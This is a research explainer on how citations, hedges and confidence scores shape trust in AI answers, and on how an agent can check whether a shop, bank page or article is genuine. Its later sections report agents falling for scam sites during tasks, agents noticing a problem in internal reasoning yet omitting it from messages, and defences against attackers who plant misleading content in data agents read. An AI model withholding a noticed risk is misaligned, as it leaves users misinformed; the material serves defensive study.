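Citations make people trust an AI's answer slightly more, even if one of the links is broken, and people rarely open the links. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" can stop some people from accepting wrong answers. Confidence scores are harder to use because people interpret them differently. All of this evidence concerns claims, such as facts about health or politics, and none of the experiments tested whether citations or confidence statements help people avoid an unsafe site.

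### Why a fall in trust can be good or bad

Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is what people report, such as how accurate they say an answer is. Reliance is whether they act on the answer. Correct reliance is whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

Users who say they trust an agent less may not be any better at accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and users accept 80% of both the right and the wrong ones, or 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. A general disclaimer that cut acceptance to 70% would leave them with 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones, so they would lose nine right answers to avoid one wrong one. A mark on doubtful answers might instead leave them with 68 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Users' reported trust could fall by a similar amount in both cases.

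*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that people who saw messages about the risks of using AI for health information trusted language models less, on every part of the trust scale, than people who saw no message. But they felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. The messages may have made people warier of all answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. Measures of trust and confidence can't show whether this happened, because someone can feel unsure and still decide correctly.

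### A broken link among good ones

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested citations and confidence displays on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same text from Google's AI Overviews, but in one of six randomly assigned forms, including a plain AI answer, an answer with references and an answer with coloured highlighting.

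After each answer, people rated on a seven-point scale how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score is the average of those five ratings. People also rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend.

| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| References, against a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
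| One bad reference, against all valid references | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Highlighting, against a plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange highlighting only, against orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a point. Each person gave nine of the 44,343 ratings, so the effect is less certain than it would be with that many independent ratings. To check the result, the researchers reshuffled people between groups 500 times. Chance alone produced an effect this large in about 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4% for sharing. References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one.

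To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one reference in some of the answers shown to each person in the references group. For five queries, the replacement link was broken, and for two, it worked but led to an irrelevant page. They left the other two queries out of this comparison because Google's original answers contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation, for example, included policies for fighting deflation.

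Neither kind of bad link made a significant difference, so references with bad links appeared to raise trust about as much as real ones in this experiment. The 95% confidence interval for a bad link's effect on trust runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.01, which means a bad link cancelled at most about half of the small gain from references.

Li and Aral conclude that references build trust even when they are invalid, but they changed only one reference in each answer. Their result shows that people don't react to one bad link among good ones, but a wholly invented list might not build as much trust. A single bad link is still a realistic mistake for an agent to make, and few readers would catch it.

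People spent about six seconds longer on answers with references, but most of that extra time came in the first three queries. Even people whose first answer had a bad link did not trust that answer significantly less. As with the padlock, many seem to have been reassured by the references without checking them.

### When sources help people reject wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people used and judged an AI's answers. In August 2024, the researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with three links to sources, some with an explanation, some with both and some with neither.

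| What came with the answer | People who gave Theta's answer when it was right | People who gave Theta's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta answered without sources or an explanation, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while adding explanations made them more likely to accept both.

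When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though fewer of them followed Theta. Researchers who measured only confidence might have concluded that the sources did harm.

The best format for an agent depends on how often it is right. Let *p* be the share of Theta's answers that are right. The share of questions that people would answer correctly is:

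with sources only: 73.4% × *p* + 31.8% × (1 − *p*)

with sources and an explanation: 79.9% × *p* + 23.1% × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is about 57%. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, adding an explanation would help them give more correct answers overall when the agent was right more often than that. But this counts every mistake equally. When Theta was wrong, people made fewer mistakes with sources alone, which matters more when a mistake is serious.

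Contradictions also helped people notice errors. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. If the effect is real, an agent that removed contradictions from its explanation without correcting the answer would make the error harder to notice.

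All the sources that Kim and colleagues supplied were real and relevant, and most were accurate as far as the researchers could check. This helps reconcile their results with Li and Aral's, because people can correct their mistakes by reading good sources, but the presence of links can also reassure people who don't read them.

### How often people open the links

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, even though the sources were good, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful in general, in which case the sources helped less than the gap suggests.

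In ordinary browsing, people open cited links far less often. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*.

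The summaries may not have caused the whole drop in clicks from 15% to 8%. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in seven countries. Google returned an AI answer for 49% of the queries phrased as questions but only 4% of those for a particular website. People looking for a particular site nearly always need to click, so searches without a summary would have had more clicks even if the summaries had no effect.

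The 1% figure includes trivial searches, such as when a film came out, where users have little reason to open the source. Still, it means an agent can't count on users to catch a bad citation.

People may also overstate how much they check. In September 2023, researchers gave 404 Americans yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with AI answers that included links. In about two thirds of cases, participants said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources, but they clicked a link in only about one third. Some may have read only the link's title. One participant assumed the AI was right if the title matched its answer.

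How often people check sources also depends on the setting. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, the participants clicked sources in 63.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The tasks differed, but people probably check more when they know a researcher is watching.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

An agent could show how confident it is instead of leaving users to judge from the sources. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed designs for such displays to eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29. Some took a confidence score to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought that a very confident chatbot must already have double-checked its answer. Several switched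 between meanings during an interview.

Someone who takes "85% confident" as the chance that an answer is right would expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, while someone who takes it to mean "already checked" has no reason to check again.

Interviewees often described a confidence score as a cue to check the evidence. One said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Interviewees wanted sources beside the score, preferably with the relevant passage quoted, because opening and reading whole pages takes effort. Some had followed links from chatbots to sites that didn't exist.

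Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025. About 96% said they checked AI answers at least some of the time. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the AI's sources, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common checks. About 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes.

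In an experiment in June 2025, the team showed each of 5,151 American AI users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

The researchers tested five indicators against a version with none:

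- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording in the answer

The confidence indicator showed both high and low confidence beside right and wrong answers alike, so it gave no real information about accuracy. It still affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62.

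The choice of indicator made little difference, and many ratings did not differ from those from the group that saw no indicator. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Indicators also seemed to have weaker effects on the medical question, where survey respondents had most wanted to know about uncertainty.

After the first ratings, the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. The indicators then no longer affected trust, unsurprisingly, since people no longer needed a clue to whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. It also fell further on average after high confidence than after low confidence. An agent that sounds sure and turns out to be wrong may therefore lose users' trust, but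 that doesn't protect users who have already acted on the answer.

Warren and colleagues measured stated trust and other opinions, but not reliance. Participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make, so they may have paid less attention to the indicator than someone who needed the answer would.

Li and Aral's coloured highlighting showed confidence more specifically, by marking individual statements. The researchers added the colours by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that conflicted with other evidence online. Participants sometimes saw both colours and sometimes only orange.

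Li and Aral's figures suggest that the orange-only version caused nearly all of the fall in trust, although they describe both versions as lowering it. If people saw the two versions equally often, the overall change of −0.16 is the average of the two versions' effects. Since those effects differ by 0.34, the effect would be about −0.33 for the orange-only version and close to zero for the version with both colours.

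The fall may have been justified, because the orange claims were disputed. But people rated each answer as a whole, so it's unclear whether they doubted the orange claims in particular. They also spent about five seconds less on highlighted answers than on plain ones. That doesn't fit the interviewees' view that low confidence is a cue to investigate, although these answers had no references to open.

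### "I'm not sure, but"

The September 2023 experiment also tested hedged wording, using eight answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. The researchers added first-person hedges to some of the answers for one group and impersonal hedges to some of the answers for another. A fourth group had no AI.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's unclear, but..." | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
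| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to trust the AI in use (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

First-person hedges lowered trust and reliance, and people answered more questions correctly, so the drop in trust was a good sign. Impersonal hedges had smaller, statistically insignificant effects on agreement and accuracy. People without AI did best, but that comparison is weak evidence about current agents, which are right far more than half the time.

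Hedging can also make people less accurate when the AI is right. Within the first-person group, participants were 8.4 points more accurate on questions the AI got wrong when its answer was hedged, but 3.0 points less accurate on questions it got right. On these figures, hedging improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4 ≈ 26%). The differences are rough, since they come from a secondary analysis of only eight questions, but they suggest that an agent that is usually right would make people less accurate overall by hedging everything.

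Small changes in an answer's wording can have large effects on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often they did so when answers began with particular phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
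| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but their results differ by 32 points. Some of that difference may be chance, because most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The much larger gap between the doubtful and the confident phrases is harder to explain by chance.

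People almost never relied on the doubtful phrases in this test, but they followed about 73% of the answers with first-person hedges in the 2023 experiment. The fluent explanations with links that followed Copilot's hedges may have offset the doubt. Developers therefore can't predict a hedge's effect from its wording alone.

Hedges might also prompt people to check citations. In a preliminary experiment that varied both, people checked more when answers were hedged. Hedges also made people less likely to accept an answer when its citation didn't match but had little effect when it did, as correct reliance requires. In the 2023 experiment, however, hedges had no clear effect on how often people clicked links.

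### Does the AI know which answers are wrong?

An AI's wording can help people judge an answer only if it reflects how likely that answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared language models' own confidence with how likely people thought the models' answers were to be right. People's confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy than the models' own. When the researchers selected explanations according to the model's confidence in each answer, this difference shrank for all three models tested, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' usual explanations had therefore left out useful information about their uncertainty.

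A model's confidence can match its average accuracy without showing which answers are wrong. If an agent is right 75% of the time and attaches "75% confident" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term "discrimination" for the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The paper cites an average of 0.79 from tests in 2024, which means the wrong answer had the higher score in about a fifth of such pairs.

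The same paper gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard more than half of its right ones. Out of 100 questions, users would receive at most about 37 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and no answer to the other 61. Showing the doubtful answers with a hedge would avoid that loss, but the result would then depend on how people react to the hedge.

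### Why these results may not carry over to shop links

Readers who doubt a claim can open the cited page to check it, but shoppers have to open a shop's link to buy anything. The 1% figure for cited sources is therefore weak evidence of how many people follow links to shops. Opening the page is also a poor way to detect a cloned shop, because the improvement that Kim and colleagues saw depended on the sources being accurate.

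Li and Aral's finding about references may apply better to shopping. If people trust an answer more because it contains links, a list of several shops could make each one look more credible, including a fake. But the researchers asked about public affairs and warn that results may differ for product searches. Shoppers about to spend their own money might examine a link more closely than people rating an answer about inflation.

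A confidence score would probably be even more ambiguous for a shop than for a fact. "90% confident" could mean that the shop is probably genuine, that its price is probably current or that it probably suits the request. An accurate score could lead a shopper to pay an impostor if the agent meant that the shop suited the request but the shopper thought it meant the shop was genuine.

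## What can an agent check about a site, and how should it report the checks?

An agent could tell the user what it checked about a shop and what it didn't, instead of giving the shop a single confidence score. The most useful checks rely on something an impostor would struggle to get, such as a link from the real company's website or an entry in a regulator's register. Seals and reviews on a shop's own pages are nearly worthless, because whoever runs the shop can write them. Agents also have to make these checks without being asked. In a recent test, they recognised nearly all fraudulent sites when asked to look for them, but often fell for them while carrying out a task.

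*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop that posed as the supermarket ALDI and was the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. The shop displayed a "Trusted Store" seal and four certifications, none with a named issuer. Its address ended in .shop, while ALDI's real Australian site is aldi.com.au. According to Google's own AI summary, ALDI did not sell such a television. An agent that read only the shop's pages would have seen the seal and certifications, and would have had to look elsewhere to find the real domain and evidence that ALDI didn't sell the television.

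### Who controls the address

A free certificate proves only control of a domain, and even the right domain can host a criminal's page. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists over 39 months. They classed 66.1% as registered for phishing and the rest as honest domains that criminals had broken into. On a hijacked domain, the certificate, the registration date and the owner's name can all be genuine.

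Registration records show when someone registered a domain and through which company. *LOKI* (2025), a system for finding scam sites, uses the domain's age and time to expiry, as well as whether the owner hid their details or used a free email address. Age is useful because fake shops rarely last. *ScamMagnifier* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,394 domains linked to fraudulent merchants and found that 97.7% lasted less than a year. A new domain can cost as little as $1. To look established, an impostor has to wait or buy an older domain, which costs more but is possible.

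Every honest shop starts with a new domain too. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites one security company that found 20% of new domains malicious and another that classed 70% as malicious, suspicious or not safe for work. The second category is much broader, and neither figure gives the chance that a new shop is fake.

The records are also incomplete. The standard public records gave Lim and colleagues registration dates for only 62.4% of the phishing domains. Privacy rules often hide the owner's name, so a hidden owner is weak evidence of fraud. A domain's age is a poor indicator of a site's accuracy. The domains in *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset for countering misinformation, had a median age of 14 years.

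A company's own website is often the best evidence of which other domains it uses. If stussy.com links to a regional shop, an impostor could fake that link only by changing the real site. A link from the shop to stussy.com proves nothing, since a fake shop can add one too. The agent also needs a reliable way to find the real site, because a clone can publish its own list of "official" domains. The method fails if the company doesn't list its other domains or, like Russell & Bromley, no longer has a site.

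An agent can start with official registers. A company register proves only that a company exists, which is weak evidence, as the second "Stripe, Inc" showed. A register of licensed banks, casinos or pharmacies proves more, because a regulator has to approve the firms on it. But an impostor can copy a real bank's licence number onto a fake page, so the agent also has to compare the page's domain with any domain the register lists. A licence doesn't guarantee good service, and most ordinary shops don't need one.

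### Lists of bad sites and automatic scores

An agent that finds a shop on a reliable list of dangerous sites has strong evidence against it, but learns very little if the shop isn't listed. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses and found that Google Safe Browsing, the list that Chrome, Firefox and Safari use, detected only 18.4% of them. Detection took 4.5 days on average, and 84% of phishing sites were offline before Google detected them.

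Suppose again that 5% of links lead to fake shops, and that Google's list includes 18.4% of those shops and no honest ones. A shop that isn't on the list would still have a 4.1% chance of being fake. This estimate is optimistic, because Bitaab and colleagues note that tools built to catch phishing often miss fake shops, which may take payments through ordinary processors and not imitate a particular brand. An impostor can also escape a list by moving to a new domain.

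These lists aren't designed to measure accuracy either. Google's list flagged only 2 of the 2,672 domains in *CRED-1*. An agent that reported "no threats found" beside a health article wouldn't tell the reader whether the advice is accurate.

Some services combine several signs into a score. ScamAdviser, for example, rates domains from 0 to 100. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceive* (Kotzias, Pachilakis and colleagues, 2025) examined its scores for 14.7 million domains and found that 42% fell between 11 and 79, which is inconclusive. About 1.7 million scored 10 or less. To be cautious, the researchers removed popular sites and any domain that fewer than two security tools had flagged, which left 341,000, or about a fifth. The domains they removed could still be dishonest, since security tools miss many fake shops, but an agent that repeated a low score would often have little other evidence for it.

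Published detection rates for fake shops vary widely. Bitaab and colleagues report that two leading detectors caught 59.3% and 23.25%. *ScamNet* (Bitaab, 2025) describes a language model that caught 95.59% after special training, up from 22.35%. These rates depend heavily on the test sites, and criminals can redesign their shops once they know what a detector looks for.

Bitaab and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that is harder to change. Payment processors give each business a merchant ID, and their checks make it hard to obtain many of them. The researchers' browser extension goes through a shop's checkout without buying anything, reads the ID and compares it with those of known fraudulent shops. Adding this check raised the better detector's rate from 59.3% to 76.7%. The check is not a complete solution, because criminals do get merchant IDs, and the researchers collected 5,278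 from fraudulent shops. Some shops also sent the buyer to a different domain at checkout, which hid the original shop from the processor.

### What other people say about a site

An agent can look for independent sources that agree with a site's claims. Ten pages that copy one press release count as one source. An impostor can build several sites that support each other, as Ahrefs did on a small scale with its planted articles about an invented brand. Existing fact-checks are much harder to fake, but they cover few sites. Google's fact-check database had at least one entry for only 67 of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1.

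People assign editorial ratings, such as NewsGuard's ratings of news sites, after examining a publisher's methods. An impostor would have to publish reliable work for some time to earn a good rating, but could instead take over a site that already has one. A rating describes the publisher as a whole, so a highly rated newspaper can still publish a mistaken article. A good specialist blog may have no rating.

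Customer reviews can reveal problems that no register records, such as a shop's refusal to give refunds. But a shop can invent the reviews on its own pages, and it can buy reviews on other platforms or ask friends to write them. Reviews on an independent platform are better evidence if they go back several years and describe specific orders. In Wu and colleagues' tests, fake reviews, seals and staff pages did not seem to fool agents. Agents were slightly more likely to fall for the scam when these were removed, though the difference could be due to chance.

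### Signed records for photos and videos

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to photos, videos and other files. A record can list the camera or AI system that made a file, the time it was made and any later edits. The signature should let software detect changes to the record after signing.

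These records are optional. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, so a missing record doesn't suggest that the content is fake. A valid record doesn't prove that the content is true either. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that whether to believe the content depends on how far the reader trusts whoever signed the record. On a shopping site, a record may not help identify the seller, because a cloned shop could copy a brand's genuine photo with its record intact. The record would correctly identify the photographer, but not the criminal running the shop.

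The standard also fails to meet its own security goals, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the standard and the tools that check its records. Someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also changed the location stored in a photo from a Google phone without the checking tool detecting the change. A file from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed it.

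Golaszewski and colleagues think the idea is promising, but that nobody should rely on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. An agent that uses these records should at least name the tool that checked the signature and give the date, since another tool might produce a different result.

### Six grounds for trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six reasons one AI agent might have to trust another. The paper is about the technical rules agents follow when dealing with each other, but most of the reasons also apply to websites. The table gives the paper's terms and shows where the evidence about a site fits.

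| Ground | What it rests on | Evidence about a site | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that somebody else endorses | Certificates, official registers, a brand's list of its domains, editorial ratings | A mistake by the endorser or control of its site. For a basic certificate, just a domain |
| Claim | A self-description | "About us" pages, seals and reviews posted by the shop | A few minutes to write it |
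| Proof | Something a computer can verify | The signature on a C2PA record | A genuine file to copy, a stolen key or a flaw in the system |
| Stake | Something the party loses by cheating | A payment account that the processor can close | Another account |
| Reputation | Past behaviour | Blocklists, domain age, independent reviews and reports | A new domain to escape a list, or an old domain and bought reviews to look established |
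| Constraint | Limits on what the party can do | None from the site, though the user can limit the agent | A harmful action that the limits still allow |

Some evidence fits more than one row. A certificate, for example, is an endorsement by a certificate authority, but it also lets a browser verify that the site holds the matching key.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough and that checks should become stricter as the possible harm rises. They would let reputation influence which agents come first in a list, but not replace basic safety checks. They compare designs without measuring anything, so their paper doesn't show how much safety each extra check would add. Their conclusion suggests that an agent should combine different grounds, because two good review scores can come from the same group of paid reviewers, while a review score and a regulator's entry are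 unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

### Agents often don't look unless someone asks

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites so agents could use them without losing real money. They gave agents based on six language models ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. Depending on the model, the agents completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of tasks. When the researchers instead asked whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams. They wrongly labeled 0% to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams, depending on the model.

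In tests with three of the models, the researchers added a short warning to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The share of tasks in which the agent fell for the scam dropped by 24 percentage points, while the share completed on honest sites dropped by 3 points. Many failures therefore seem to happen because the agent isn't looking for fraud, rather than because it can't recognise it.

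The 97% is probably too high for the open web, because the researchers made sure that every scam site showed a clear warning sign before the harmful step. A careful clone of a real shop may show none, and to catch it an agent would have to check other sources, such as registers, brands' own lists of domains and independent reports. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 attempts.

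### How an agent can handle unreliable text

Two proposals aim to improve how agents judge what they read. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that an attacker can mislead an agent with plain false information, without hiding any instructions in a page. Filters that look for hidden commands don't catch this. Schlichtkrull wants agents to work more like human fact-checkers, in five steps:

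- choose which claims are worth checking
- look for outside evidence
- judge how reliable each source is
- decide what to believe
- explain the decision to the user

To test part of this, Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document on a subject such as health, finance or charity. Each model had to decide whether to include the document in a summary for the user.

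| Extra information the model received | Misleading documents passed on (average of 19 models) |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| A sentence refuting the document | 39% |
| A critical description of the source | 15% |
| Both | 5% |

Information about the source helped more than a correction of the claim. But Schlichtkrull wrote both the source information and the corrections, so the test shows how models use good evidence, not whether they can find it. He notes that the best automatic fact-checkers correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real claims. The published results also cover only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The figures don't show how many good documents the warnings would have led models to reject. The models are at least a year old, and newer ones might pass on fewer misleading documents without help.

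For the fifth step, Schlichtkrull cites research in which explanations reduced people's overreliance on AI only when the explanations were easy to understand. An agent that explains why it rejected a source should therefore give a short, plain reason.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) deals with pages and data that mix several sources. A food delivery platform, for example, calculates a restaurant's rating, but the restaurant writes its own description. If the description states a higher rating, an agent may believe it and order from the wrong place. A person would probably notice who had written each part, but an agent often receives everything as one block of text.

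Before the agent sees the text, PIPES checks whether each part contains the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For structured data such as a restaurant listing, the developers specify in advance who controls each field and what it should contain. For emails and web pages, PIPES bases these expectations on the agent's task. If the agent opened an inbox to find a GitHub login code, PIPES checks that the text contains a code and comes from GitHub. In the tests, it deleted any part that failed either check, although it could also warn the user or ask for approval.

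The researchers tested PIPES against an automated attacker that controlled one part of the data. The attacker had up to ten attempts per case and could see why earlier ones had failed. PIPES cut the share of successful attacks from 84.7% to 2.3% with one model and from 21.6% to 1.1% with another. The agents still did their normal tasks about as well as before. This is strong evidence that PIPES works against this kind of attack, because the attacker could adapt to the defence.

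PIPES doesn't check whether information is true. A false statement can pass if it comes from the expected source and nothing more trusted contradicts it. On a cloned shop, the criminal controls every part of the page, so there may be no better source to compare it with. PIPES could keep a seller's text from overriding a marketplace's own rating, but the agent would still need outside evidence to tell whether an independent shop is real.

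### A report in four parts

An agent that checks a site still has to tell the user what it found, and agents often leave out what they noticed. Wu and colleagues examined 220 cases in which an agent had noted a specific problem with a scam site, gone ahead anyway and written a message with its final action. In 164 of them, the agent mentioned the problem in its internal reasoning but never in its messages.

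A useful report would state the claim, the check behind it, who made the check and when, and what the agent did not check. The claim should be narrow, such as "this domain belongs to the bank", because users read far too much into words like "secure" and "verified". Describing the check lets a user or another program repeat it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly argues that signed media records work best when people can inspect and challenge the claims instead of seeing only a badge.

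Naming who made the check shows whether the agent confirmed something or merely read it. "The shop says it is an official seller" and "the brand lists this shop as an official seller" are very different evidence. The date of the check matters because sites change hands and fake ones may last only hours.

The last part is necessary because an agent often can't find everything a user would want to know. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tested how much software could learn from the public pages of 330 online merchants in the United States and Canada. The software could determine the full price, including tax and delivery, at only 18 of them and failed at 178, mostly because the pages didn't give the tax. An agent that quoted a price without mentioning the missing tax would leave users to assume the price was complete.

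In an answer, the report can be one short sentence, with the rest available on request. The examples below are invented.

| | Shop | Bank login page | Health article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the answer | "The bag's maker lists this shop as a seller, but I haven't checked its returns policy." | "The banking regulator lists this as your bank's website, but I haven't checked the login page itself." | "The national health service published this advice, but I haven't checked whether it suits you." |
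| Claim | The shop is an approved seller. | The domain belongs to the bank. | The article comes from the health service. |
| Check | The maker's website links to the shop's domain. | The domain matches the one in the regulator's register. | The page is on the health service's own domain. |
| Who and when | The maker wrote the list. The agent read it today. | The regulator updated the entry in October. The agent read it today. | The health service reviewed the article in March. The agent read it today. |
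| Not checked | Returns, stock and delivery times | Whether criminals have changed the page | The user's other conditions and medicines, and research since March |

Each sentence about a site should mention only one thing the agent couldn't confirm, because a full list would make every answer tedious. The agent should choose the one that could harm the user most at the next step. For an unfamiliar shop, that may be who owns it, so the agent could say, "This shop has the bag, but I couldn't confirm who runs it."

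The report is useful only if the agent made the checks, and a language model can write that it consulted a register when it didn't. The software that runs the agent should therefore fill in the pages visited and the times from its own log. Wu and colleagues similarly compared agents' statements about completed actions with a record of what had happened on the site in their tests.

### What if nobody reads it?

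Most users probably won't open the details, just as few people opened Chrome's information panel or the sources in Google's AI summaries. They are more likely to read the sentence in the answer, since it is part of the text they asked for, but people in a hurry will skip that too. If a site is probably fraudulent, a sentence beside the link is not enough protection.

The form could still help people who never read it. An agent that has to state what it checked must either make a check or admit that it made none. In Wu and colleagues' tests, agents fell for far fewer scams when given a short instruction to check for them. Requiring the form might have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this. A second program could also read the form and stop the agent if the domain didn't match the register. After a fraud, the user's bank could see what the agent had relied on.

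People who do read the sentence could take too much comfort from it, as survey respondents did from the accurate statement in Chrome's panel. For example, "The bag's maker lists this shop as a seller" could reassure people about refunds or delivery. Including the most important thing the agent hasn't checked in the same sentence may limit this, but users will soon stop noticing if every answer ends with "I haven't checked its returns policy". So the agent should check the returns policy when it can, and include that warning only when it can't.

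## When should an agent warn, withhold a link or say nothing?

After checking a site, an agent has to decide whether to give the user the link. That depends on how likely the site is to be bad and on what the user could gain or lose there. On plausible figures, a 2% risk is too high for an unfamiliar shop and far too high for a bank's login page, but acceptable for most news articles. If the agent puts warnings on some links, users may assume that it has checked the others and found them safe.

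### How much risk is acceptable?

Let *p* be the chance that a link is bad, *B* the benefit of a good link and *L* the loss from a bad one. If the user opens the link and relies on it, the average result is:

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

If withholding the link brings no benefit and no loss, the link is worth giving only when this average is above zero. Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk:

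*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a good link saves a shopper £5 in time and money, while a fake shop costs them £275, made up of £250 for a bag that never arrives and £25 worth of trouble replacing a card. On average, the link is worth sending only if the chance that the shop is fake is below 5 ÷ 280, or about 1.8%. The agent therefore needs more than 55 good links for every bad one.

The limit is very different for other kinds of link. All the amounts below are invented.

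| Link | Benefit if good | Loss if bad | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | £0.50 | £5 | 9.1% |
| Unfamiliar shop | £5 | £275 | 1.8% |
| Bank login page | £1 | £2,000 | 0.05% |

A "bad" news article here means a seriously inaccurate one, which usually does its reader little harm. The limit would be much lower for an article about medicine doses. For the bank, giving the link has little benefit because most customers can reach the login page another way, while a fake page could cost them much of the money in their account.

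Podqi's chatbots recommended a risky site in about 5% of their answers, well above the limit for a shop. But that average covers shops with very different risks, and an agent that can tell them apart doesn't have to withhold every link. Suppose a shop has a 5% chance of being fake, and the agent has a check that rejects 90% of fake shops and 10% of real ones. A shop that passes has only a 0.6% chance of being fake. The average shopper gains £2.90 if the agent links only to shops that pass, but loses £9 if it links to every shop. However, the check also removes the links to one in ten real shops.

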